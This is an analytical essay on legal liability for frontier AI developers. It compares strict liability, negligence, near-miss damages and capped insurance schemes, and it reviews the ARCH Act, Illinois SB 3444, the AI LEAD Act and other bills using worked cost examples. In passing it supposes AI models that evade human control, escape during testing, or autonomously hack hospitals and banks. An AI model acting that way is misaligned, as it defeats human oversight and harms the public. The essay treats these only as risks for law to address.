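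Ramakrishnan's example is vaccines, which have large external benefits because they also protect unvaccinated people. In the early 1980s, many parents blamed the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough for brain damage in their children. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales, according to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). A 1986 act of Congress requires families to claim from a no-fault fund, financed by a tax on each dose, before suing a manufacturer.

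Ramakrishnan quotes the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, who writes that vaccine research flourished after manufacturers gained this protection and that regulators approved several new vaccines. The economist Amy Finkelstein found that three policy changes, including the 1986 act, were associated with a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials for new vaccines. The other two changes increased demand for vaccines, so this figure does not isolate the effect of liability.

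The vaccine case shows that lawsuits can drive out a product that does far more good than harm. It is weaker evidence against making companies pay for harm they really cause, because many of the injuries that parents blamed on the vaccine probably had other causes. The 1986 act also kept a charge on the product through the tax. A similar fund for AI could compensate victims without a lawsuit, but a flat tax, like Trout's training fee, would do little to reward careful developers.

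### Small firms, uncertainty and competition

Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, fears that liability rules would hurt small developers most. According to Weil, Frazier argues that companies would have to follow dozens of different state laws and that norms for AI are too new for judges to apply consistently. He therefore supported a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state regulation of AI.

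Weil replies that strict liability doesn't prescribe precautions that could vary from state to state, since a company only has to pay for the harm it does. He also thinks disagreement about the dangers of AI is a reason to prefer liability, because a court can wait and charge for the harm that actually happens.

Under strict liability, states could still disagree about which harms count, what proof of causation victims need and how much they can recover, so it would not remove the differences between states as completely as Weil suggests. Weil accepts that there is an argument for a single federal rule. His point about disagreement is stronger for ordinary compensation than for near-miss damages, because a jury awarding near-miss damages would have to estimate the risk that people disagree about.

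A small firm would not need a compliance department under strict liability, but it might need expensive insurance, especially if the law required it. Uninsured small firms could have an unfair advantage because they have little to lose. A rule limited to frontier developers would spare most start-ups for now. However, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) points out that the frontier moves quickly, so a threshold that covers only the largest models today will eventually cover smaller firms. Ball would regulate particular companies instead of particular models.

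Dean Ball, a policy researcher, is more worried about uncertainty. In *How Should AI Liability Work?* (2025), he writes that American courts greatly expanded manufacturers' liability in the mid-twentieth century, partly in the hope that companies would compete to make safer products. By the 1980s, vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers, day-care centres and towns were struggling to afford insurance or even find it. New products are especially hard to insure because they have no accident record. Ball also reports that only about half the money from tort cases reaches victims, compared with about 85% under the vaccine programme.

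One of Ball's examples is a school groundskeeper who developed cancer after spilling the weedkiller Roundup on himself. A San Francisco jury awarded $289 million against its maker, Monsanto, although the US Environmental Protection Agency considered the chemical unlikely to cause cancer. The award fell to $21 million on appeal. The evidence was less one-sided than Ball suggests, because the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified the chemical as probably carcinogenic. But he identifies a real problem. Strict liability gives companies the right incentives only if courts are usually right about causation. A developer that expects juries to blame it for harm it did not cause will hold back some models that do more good than harm, even if there are no external benefits.

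Weil thinks the fear that liability would discourage innovation is overstated. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, companies will have strong reasons to invest in it even if they must pay for the harm it causes. He compares this to charging for pollution, which makes sense even though polluters produce useful goods such as steel and electricity. His argument addresses the objection that paying for harm is expensive, but not Ball's objection that courts may charge the wrong amount.

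Ball would instead protect developers from tort claims over their customers' misuse if they join a government-authorised private certification scheme. Developers would be much more certain about their liability. But if the scheme's standards were too low, the victims of misuse would bear the losses, and Weil does not think anyone yet knows which standards would be high enough.

Strict liability might also burden American firms while doing little about the risks from their foreign rivals. An American court can collect damages from OpenAI much more easily than from a foreign company that publishes its weights and owns nothing in the United States. The effect on published models is harder to judge. Weil objects to giving China free access to some of the most powerful American models. Ramakrishnan notes the opposing argument that freely available American models could spread American technology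 abroad and help the United States set international norms.

### Risks that companies would rather not find

Liability can also discourage companies from finding out how dangerous their products are. Ramakrishnan explains that a record of thorough testing can help a company show that it took reasonable care, but the same record may help victims prove what caused their injuries or win punitive damages.

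The same problem arises in lawsuits over toxic chemicals. But regulators can order chemical companies and carmakers to test their products or report hazards, which gives those companies a reason to look for dangers. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable system for AI. He finds this especially worrying because society depends heavily on developers to investigate the worst risks, such as models that evade human control or help someone build a biological weapon.

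There is some evidence that publishing information about risks leads to lawsuits. From 1999 to 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration kept some reports of problems with about 100 types of medical device out of its public database. Galasso and Luo studied device firms and found that whether such reports were public significantly affected the likelihood of litigation. This shows why firms might prefer not to publish the problems they find, though it does not show that they stopped looking for them.

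To compare the two liability rules, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden flaw that will do $100 million of harm. A test costs $1 million, and if it finds the flaw, a $5 million repair removes three quarters of the danger. Testing and any repair therefore cost $1.5 million on average and reduce the expected harm from $10 million to $2.5 million. Victims have only a 20% chance of proving that the flaw caused the harm if nobody tested for it, but are certain to prove it if there is a test report.

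| Liability rule | Developer's expected cost if it skips the test | Developer's expected cost if it tests and repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $2 million | $4 million |
| Negligence, if juries expect the test and accept the repair as reasonable care | $2 million | $1.5 million |
| Negligence, if juries do not expect the test | $0 | $1.5 million |
| Negligence, if juries expect the test but blame the developer for releasing a model with a known danger | $2 million | $4 million |

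Under strict liability, the developer saves $2 million by not running the test, even though it would make society $6 million better off. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability makes evidence about causation more costly to a company, because victims who have that evidence don't also need to prove carelessness. A negligence rule gives the developer more reason to test if juries expect the test and reward the developer for acting on the results. It gives no more reason to test if juries hold the findings against the developer, or if the danger is so new that nobody expects a test for it.

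Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence is worse in one respect, because evidence of what a company knew matters more when victims have to prove fault. Strict liability only partly removes this problem, because victims can still use such evidence to seek punitive damages, and jurors angered by it may award more for pain and suffering.

The developer in this example is reluctant to test because a test report would make it easier for victims to prove their case. If victims had more than a 40% chance of proving it without the report, a strictly liable developer would be better off testing. Rules that prevent companies from benefiting from missing logs would therefore also give them more reason to look for dangers.

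Near-miss damages could make companies more reluctant to estimate catastrophic risks, since Weil would base the award on what the developer knew or should have known at release. In his clinical trial example, one internal memo with a higher estimate could add billions of dollars to the award. The "should have known" standard is meant to keep developers from benefiting from ignorance, but victims would have to show what a test would have found if someone had run it.

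Disclosure laws can correct part of this. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to disclose their precautions against some severe kinds of misuse. A law that required them to publish dangerous findings would make it harder to hide a known risk, but it could also give them another reason not to look for risks. Such a law would work better with a duty to investigate, enforced by people who do not lose money when they find a problem.

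A legislature could also bar victims from using a developer's own test results in court. Developers would then have less to fear from testing, but victims would lose some of their best evidence. A developer that found a serious flaw and released the model anyway might escape the consequences.

Ramakrishnan suggests penalties instead. A developer that lost a lawsuit would pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not employed independent investigators. After a catastrophe, its directors could have to pay personally if they had not brought in outsiders. This would give them something to lose even if the company was going bankrupt anyway.

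But penalties that depend on a successful lawsuit have to be very large. In the example, the chance that the untested flaw does harm and the victims win is only 2%, so under strict liability the extra damages would have to exceed $100 million to make testing worthwhile. A regulator that could reliably detect a skipped test would need a fine of only a little over $2 million, and could impose it before anyone got hurt. Ramakrishnan also doubts that penalties after the fact would be enough. He wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks, and to give independent experts or officials the power to check that they do.

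## What the bills would do

As of December 2026, neither Congress nor any state appears to have made AI developers strictly liable for catastrophes. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute would make developers pay for a disaster even if they had been careful. An Illinois bill that OpenAI supported would instead shield careless developers from that liability. None of the main bills includes Weil's near-miss damages.

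### The ARCH Act

The Future of Life Institute published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act) in July 2026 as a model bill for state legislators to introduce. No state appears to have enacted it.

The bill's main clause declares that developing, training and releasing a frontier model is abnormally dangerous, and makes the developer strictly liable for all catastrophic harm the model causes. Victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. The developer could not argue in its defense that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design. The declaration also settles two questions on which victims might otherwise lose in court: whether AI is too common to count as abnormally dangerous, and whether strict liability covers companies that release dangerous things for others to use.

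Harm is catastrophic if it reaches any one of four thresholds:

- 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness to 500 people;
- more than $1 billion of property damage;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

If each life is valued at $10 million, 100 deaths amount to $1 billion, so the thresholds for deaths and property roughly match. The infrastructure threshold has no number, so courts would have to decide whether, say, a two-hour blackout was significant.

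A developer could meet any of the first three thresholds without causing a disaster, because deaths and injuries can add up over twelve months across all its models, and so can property damage. Strict liability could therefore cover a lot of ordinary harm. In the earlier example about medicine doses, the chatbot's answers caused one death every ten years on average, so a developer whose models had 1,000 equally risky uses would expect 100 deaths a year. It would then be strictly liable for overdoses and wrong diagnoses, and Ramakrishnan's worry about overcautious chatbots would apply after all. A legislature that wanted to cover only disasters could require the deaths to come from one event.

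A company counts as a frontier developer under the bill if it has carried out a training run of more than 10^26 computing operations (a figure that each state could change) and develops, maintains or controls a general-purpose model capable of catastrophic harm. The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), describes the covered models as ones trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the bill applies that number to the company, not the model. A large developer would therefore be liable for a small model that was unusually good at biology, while a start-up that had never done a large training run would not be liable for the same model.

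If several frontier developers contributed to a model, they would be jointly liable, meaning victims could collect the full damages from any of them. Suppose one company trains a model, a second improves it, and the resulting model causes $3 billion of harm. If the second company has only $500 million, the first would have to pay the remaining $2.5 billion. A developer that paid more than its share could recover the excess from the others, in proportion to how much each contributed to the harm.

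The chain also includes the developer of any model that another frontier developer "distilled" to make the harmful one, meaning that it trained the harmful model on the older model's outputs. A rival can do this without permission. If a foreign company did this to an American model and the copy caused a catastrophe, victims might collect all their damages from the American developer, even though it had not profited from the copying. The bill does not distinguish between authorised and unauthorised copying. It does exclude anyone whose contribution was too remote to be a proximate cause, and a court might apply that exception here.

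**Published weights.** A developer that publishes a model's weights is strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use or modified version of the model for five years after release. This rule is narrower than the general rule for other releases, which has no time limit and does not require the harm to be foreseeable. If courts treated the five-year clause as the only rule for published weights, a developer would owe nothing for a disaster in the sixth year, whereas one that had sold access would still be liable. The bill also does not help victims find out whose model the criminals used. It therefore does not resolve Ramakrishnan's concern that strict liability could encourage developers to publish weights.

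The bill covers harm to a state's residents, harm within its borders, and any catastrophe caused by a model that people in the state could use. Large commercial models are available nationwide, so one state's statute could govern a disaster far outside its borders. Developers would surely challenge this in court.

**Exemptions.** Cloud providers, suppliers of data and tools, universities, ordinary users, and businesses that use or resell a model are not liable under the bill unless they belong to the same corporate group as the developer. They can still be liable under other laws, so a hospital that used a model carelessly could face a negligence claim.

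The institute complains that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller firms that cannot test or fix the model. The bill voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to cover (indemnify) a frontier developer's liability. It also overrides terms that force victims into arbitration or limit what they can recover.

The indemnity clause is broader than its purpose requires. A liability insurance policy is another party's agreement to indemnify the developer, so the clause, read literally, would make a developer's insurance for catastrophes unenforceable. Victims could then collect only from the developer's own assets. A court would probably avoid that result, because the bill's findings refer to smaller companies and not to insurers, but a legislature should add an exception for insurance. The bill also does not require developers to carry insurance, which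 both Weil and Trout consider essential.

**Enforcement.** Victims can sue individually or as a class within six years of discovering the injury. The state attorney general can seek court orders and civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit if the case involves critical infrastructure. It is unclear what would count as a violation, since the liability clause does not prohibit anything. For a disaster that killed 300 people, the maximum penalty would be $5 million if the whole disaster counted as one violation, or $1.5 billion if each death counted separately.

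### Accidents below the thresholds

The ARCH Act would not apply to an accident that kills 99 people and crosses no other threshold, although Weil's design depends on these smaller accidents. The victims' families would keep every claim they have under existing law, including negligence, but would gain nothing from the bill.

The ARCH Act therefore changes a developer's incentives mainly within a limited range of harm. Ordinary law applies below about $1 billion, and once harm exceeds the developer's assets and any insurance, additional harm costs the developer nothing. For a developer that could pay $50 billion, the Act's strict liability has its full effect only on disasters that cost between $1 billion and $50 billion. Disasters of that size matter a great deal, but the argument for near-miss damages concerns larger ones.

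The Future of Life Institute's second model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, covers smaller accidents, with no minimum number of victims. It would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Distributors and businesses that use a model could share the liability. Victims would have to prove that the model was defective, and courts would consider how well the developer had tested it, whether its safeguards were "reasonably robust" against jailbreaking, and whether people could intervene in time to stop it.

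These factors are close to the ones a court would consider in a negligence case, so a developer that had taken every known precaution would have a good chance of winning. The bill would help plaintiffs more with evidence. Developers would have to keep logs, test results and incident reports for at least six years, and if they could not produce them, the court could assume that the missing records would have hurt their case. This rule resembles Yao's proposal on missing logs and would also do little about published weights.

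### Illinois SB 3444

Illinois Senate Bill 3444 uses nearly the same thresholds as the ARCH Act for the opposite purpose. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced it on 4 February 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, the bill would protect a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage.

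The shield would cover a disaster of that size only if the harm involved a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. If hackers used a model to black out a city and directed each step themselves, their victims could still sue the developer for negligence.

A developer can qualify for the shield by publishing a safety protocol and a transparency report before release, though it can redact trade secrets. It can also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety rules for the most capable general-purpose models, or by agreeing to let a federal agency test its models. PPC Land describes publishing the protocol as the condition for the shield, so a developer that published a good protocol and then carelessly failed to follow it might keep its protection, as long as the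 failure was not reckless.

Under the cut-off, a careless developer whose model helped terrorists kill 99 people with a biological weapon could owe the victims' families $990 million, but it would owe nothing if the attack seriously injured one more person. Ordinary law already gives developers too little reason to worry about harm they could never pay for, and the Illinois bill would extend that problem to harm they could easily pay for.

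OpenAI testified in favour of the bill. Its representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, warned against a patchwork of state requirements that would cause friction without making people much safer, and the company said the bill focused on serious harm while still letting people use the technology. A shield gives developers certainty, which Ball considers important, and the prospect of immunity would give them a strong reason to publish safety information. But California already requires some disclosures from frontier developers without giving them immunity, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027.

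Anthropic and the Secure AI Project opposed the bill. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project said that 90% of people in an Illinois poll were against exempting AI companies from liability, though an opponent's poll is weak evidence. Cunningham wrote in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief for developers. The bill faced a committee deadline on 24 April and does not appear to have passed. By June, a congressional list of leading state laws on frontier AI safety included a different Illinois measure, SB 315.

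Senator Cynthia Lummis has proposed a narrower exchange in Congress. According to PYMNTS, developers would have to publish a model card and key design specifications to gain immunity, and the immunity would apply only when licensed professionals, such as doctors and engineers, used their products.

Legislators in other states, including Rhode Island and New York, have proposed greater liability for developers. Rhode Island's 2025 bill would impose strict liability. Neither state appears to have enacted its bill.

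### Strict liability with a cap

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) suggests copying the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law that governs liability for American nuclear accidents. Nuclear companies carry insurance and also fund a shared pool that pays if one company's policy runs out. The law limits their total liability. The worst American nuclear accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to payments of about $71 million for claims and legal costs, according to PPC Land.

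Trout would apply three rules to frontier developers:

- *Strict*: the developer pays even if it was careful.
- *Exclusive*: victims can claim only from the developer, not from the businesses that used its model.
- *Limited*: the law caps the total, and the developer must carry insurance for it.

The rules would cover events that cause catastrophic losses or "easily could have caused" them. This is broader than the ARCH Act, because someone injured in a near miss could recover damages without proving carelessness. The developer would still pay only for the injuries that happened.

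Insolvency already caps what a developer can pay, as Trout points out, so a higher legal cap can increase the incentive to be careful if the developer must insure the whole amount. Suppose a release has a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, which makes the expected harm $2 billion. With no legal cap and no insurance, a developer that can pay $50 billion expects to pay 0.2% of that, or $100 million. If the law caps liability at $200 billion and requires insurance for all of it, the expected payout is $400 million, and the insurer would charge at least that much. The capped rule would therefore give this developer four times as much reason to prevent the catastrophe.

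However, a cap would reduce the expected payment of a company that could pay more than the cap. A developer with $500 billion would expect to pay $1 billion without a cap and $400 million with one. Trout intends the cap to be well above what developers could pay themselves, and mentions $200 billion as a level above which liability would probably not produce more care. Google and Meta are each worth far more than that, so a single cap of $200 billion would protect them from damages they could afford. Legislators would have to set the cap much higher or vary it with company size.

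Trout also argues that without a cap, premiums would be prohibitive and developers might withhold models that help people who never pay for them. Above a certain point, Trout expects extra liability to reduce developers' activity rather than make them more careful. Defenders of strict liability could accept this prediction and still object to the cap, because strict liability is partly meant to reduce harmful activity.

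Compulsory insurance would also correct for developers' optimism about risk. Trout expects the most successful developers to be the ones that most underestimate the danger, since they will invest and release systems most boldly. A premium makes a company pay now for an uncertain future loss, whatever its leaders believe. Nuclear insurers also send engineers to inspect plants. The nuclear industry's own safety institute once told a power company's board about warnings that its managers had ignored, and the board dismissed the chief executive and chief operating officer.

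Enough insurance would be hard to find. Weil said in 2024 that the largest policies were $10 billion, which is a twentieth of $200 billion. If insurers covered no more than that, a developer with few assets would expect to pay only $20 million for the catastrophe in the example. Trout expects insurers to pool their capacity, as they do for nuclear power, and would have the government cover the risks that insurers cannot.

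Weil objects to copying only the financial half of the nuclear system. He told Politico, in remarks that PPC Land reproduces, that scientists understand fairly well which rules prevent nuclear accidents but have no comparable consensus about AI. He thinks that having the government cover the largest losses without such rules would be "like giving up on policy for mitigating those risks". Under a cap, the developer gains nothing by preventing losses above the limit, whoever bears them. Trout agrees that liability and insurance cannot fully replace regulation, but hopes that insurers will work out which precautions are effective and then lobby for rules that require them. The case for accepting a cap therefore depends partly on whether insurers do this before a catastrophe occurs.

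### Bills in Congress

The most developed federal liability bill is the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937), which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on 29 September 2025. It would let people sue over AI systems in federal court and classify those systems as products, which would settle whether a chatbot is a product or a service for claims under the act. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compares AI to a toy car that breaks and injures a child, whose parents can sue the maker.

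Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) lists the claims that victims could bring against a developer: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability. A business that used the system could be liable for modifying or misusing it, but could ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer was available and solvent.

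Victims would get some help with proof. The text on congress.wiki allows a court to infer that a defect caused the harm, without evidence of a specific defect, if the accident was of a kind that ordinarily results from one. Victims would not have to show that a safer alternative existed if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The inference resembles Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule, except that the court infers a defect instead of carelessness. Geistfeld's warning about a perfection tax applies here because courts could end up treating every failure of a safety measure as a defect.

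The contents page of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* also lists a requirement that foreign AI providers register an agent. This would make it easier to sue a foreign company, but victims could still collect nothing if the company owned no property in the United States. The bill went to the committee and does not appear to have come out of it.

Hawley chaired a hearing on attacks by AI agents on 30 September 2026. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that he wanted companies to be held responsible for reckless design if their agents crashed a hospital emergency room or shut down a bank. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor, urged Congress to go further and make developers strictly liable. He also warned that criminal law might not work well because hacking offences often require proof of intent, a standard that legislators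 wrote for human hackers. Several other Republicans were more concerned about falling behind China, and Democrats focused on mandatory safety standards.

Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy then introduced a bill on civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). It does not adopt Ohm's suggestion. According to a Chinese-language news report (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*), the bill, called the AI Agent Accountability Act, would make a developer liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. This negligence standard is easier to prove than the recklessness Hawley had described. An agent's operators would be liable if they knew that it would recklessly cause damage.

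This bill would cover stolen data and financial losses, which the abnormally dangerous activity doctrine usually does not. It would do less to address the failures that concern Weil most, which no known precaution would prevent.

On 7 October Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which concerns harm by AI agents. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Weil is most concerned about third parties. A discussion draft is a request for comments, and Trahan does not appear to have formally introduced the bill.

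Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, circulated a draft in March 2026 that would create a duty of care for developers. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes this as a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, which is closer to ordinary negligence than to strict liability. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed will lapse when the new Congress begins in early January 2027.

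### Whether Congress would override state law

If a state adopted the ARCH Act, Congress could override it. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress in a policy framework to override state AI laws, arguing that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". On 4 June Trahan and the Republican representative Jay Obernolte released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that the draft would prohibit state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years.

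The draft would leave much of tort law unchanged. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), people would keep their common-law remedies, including product liability claims, and states could still regulate what happens after a company deploys a model. A state court could still hold that frontier AI is abnormally dangerous, because that doctrine is part of the common law.

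The ARCH Act's legal position would have been more doubtful because it is a statute and names development and training as well as release. A developer could argue that it targets development. A state could reply that the act regulates nothing and only makes companies pay for harm, most of which would happen after deployment. Legislators could have reduced the legal risk by applying strict liability only to a model's release, but then the act might not have covered a model that escaped during testing.

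House Democrats' AI commission refused to support the draft on the day it appeared. In July, Trahan, Obernolte and four colleagues introduced a revised version of its frontier provisions as the FRONTIER Act. *What They're Saying*, from Trahan's office, describes the act's override of state law as narrower. Her office's *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* describes a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and catastrophic risk reporting. That standard seems less likely to displace a state liability law. The bill does not appear to have passed.

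The FRONTIER Act could help people who sue. It would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits and report serious safety incidents, which is close to the duty to investigate that Ramakrishnan wants. The audits and reports would make it harder for developers to avoid liability by not looking for dangers, and would give courts more evidence about what reasonable developers do.

The AI LEAD Act would override only state laws that conflict with it and would let states go further, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. A state could then make developers strictly liable for catastrophes, in addition to their federal liability for defective products.

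### Two biological attacks

The table compares the main proposals. The last column shows only what each one would add to existing law, under which a reckless developer can already owe punitive damages.

| Proposal | Who pays | Fault standard | Threshold | Cap | Punitive element |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weil's proposal | Developer | Strict | None | None | Near-miss damages, without proof of malice |
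| ARCH Act | Every frontier developer in the chain | Strict | 100 deaths, 500 injuries, $1 billion of property damage or disrupted infrastructure | None | Civil penalties, usually up to $5 million per violation |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Developers, distributors and deployers | Defective model | None | None | None |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Developer | Intent or recklessness | Shield begins at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage | No liability at all if the shield applies | None |
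| Trout's proposal | Developer alone, through its insurer | Strict | An event that caused or easily could have caused a catastrophe | Yes | None |
| AI LEAD Act | Developer, sometimes deployer | Mainly defective product | None | None | No near-miss damages |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developer and operator | Negligence for developers, knowledge for operators | Hacking only | None reported | Criminal penalties |

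Suppose that terrorists pay for ordinary access to a frontier model and use it to design a virus. In one version, the virus kills 300 people, which at $10 million a life is $3 billion of harm. In the other, it spreads poorly and makes 20 people seriously ill, which at $500,000 each is $10 million of harm. The victims can prove that the attack would have failed without the model, and the court rejects the argument that the terrorists' crime breaks the chain of causation. The developer can pay, was not reckless, and has published the documents that Illinois would require. If the developer was careless, the harm would not have happened without that carelessness.

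| Rule | 300 deaths, careful developer | 300 deaths, careless developer | 20 injuries, careful developer | 20 injuries, careless developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | $0 | $3 billion | $0 | $10 million |
| ARCH Act | $3 billion | $3 billion | $0 | $10 million |
| Illinois SB 3444 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $10 million |
| Trout's proposal | $3 billion | $3 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
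| Weil's proposal | $3 billion plus near-miss damages | $3 billion plus near-miss damages | $10 million plus near-miss damages | $10 million plus near-miss damages |

Under the ARCH Act, the 20 people who fell ill could recover damages only through an ordinary negligence claim. Under Trout's proposal, they could recover even from a careful developer, but they would have to show that the attack could easily have become a catastrophe. Showing this would be simple if the virus had one correctable flaw, but much harder if it could never have spread.

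Under the AI LEAD Act or the institute's product liability bill, both groups of victims would have to show that the model was defective. They would probably win if the developer had left out standard safeguards, but might lose if the terrorists had found a way around good ones. The AI Agent Accountability Act would not apply to either attack unless an agent had also hacked into something, such as a laboratory's computers.

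The failed attack matters more for deterrence than its $10 million in harm suggests. Suppose a careful developer can pay up to $50 billion, and its release creates three risks. A 0.1% chance of the attack that kills 300 people adds $3 million in expected harm, a 1% chance of the failed attack adds $100,000, and a one-in-50,000 chance of a pandemic that does $1 trillion of harm adds $20 million. The total expected harm is $23.1 million.

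Under the ARCH Act, the developer expects to pay $3 million for the deadly attack and nothing for the failed one. It expects to pay $1 million for the pandemic, because it can pay only a twentieth of that loss. The total is $4 million, about a sixth of the expected harm. Under Trout's proposal with a fully insured cap of $200 billion, the total is $7.1 million. Of the $3.1 million increase, $100,000 comes from covering the failed attack and the rest comes from the insurance.

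Under Weil's proposal, near-miss damages would have to make up the missing $19 million. If courts awarded them only after the failed attack, and victims always won, the award would have to be $1.9 billion, or 190 times the compensation. The constitutional limit on punitive damages would probably prevent that. Adding a near-miss clause to the ARCH Act would therefore not be enough unless the legislature also found a form of payment that the courts would uphold.
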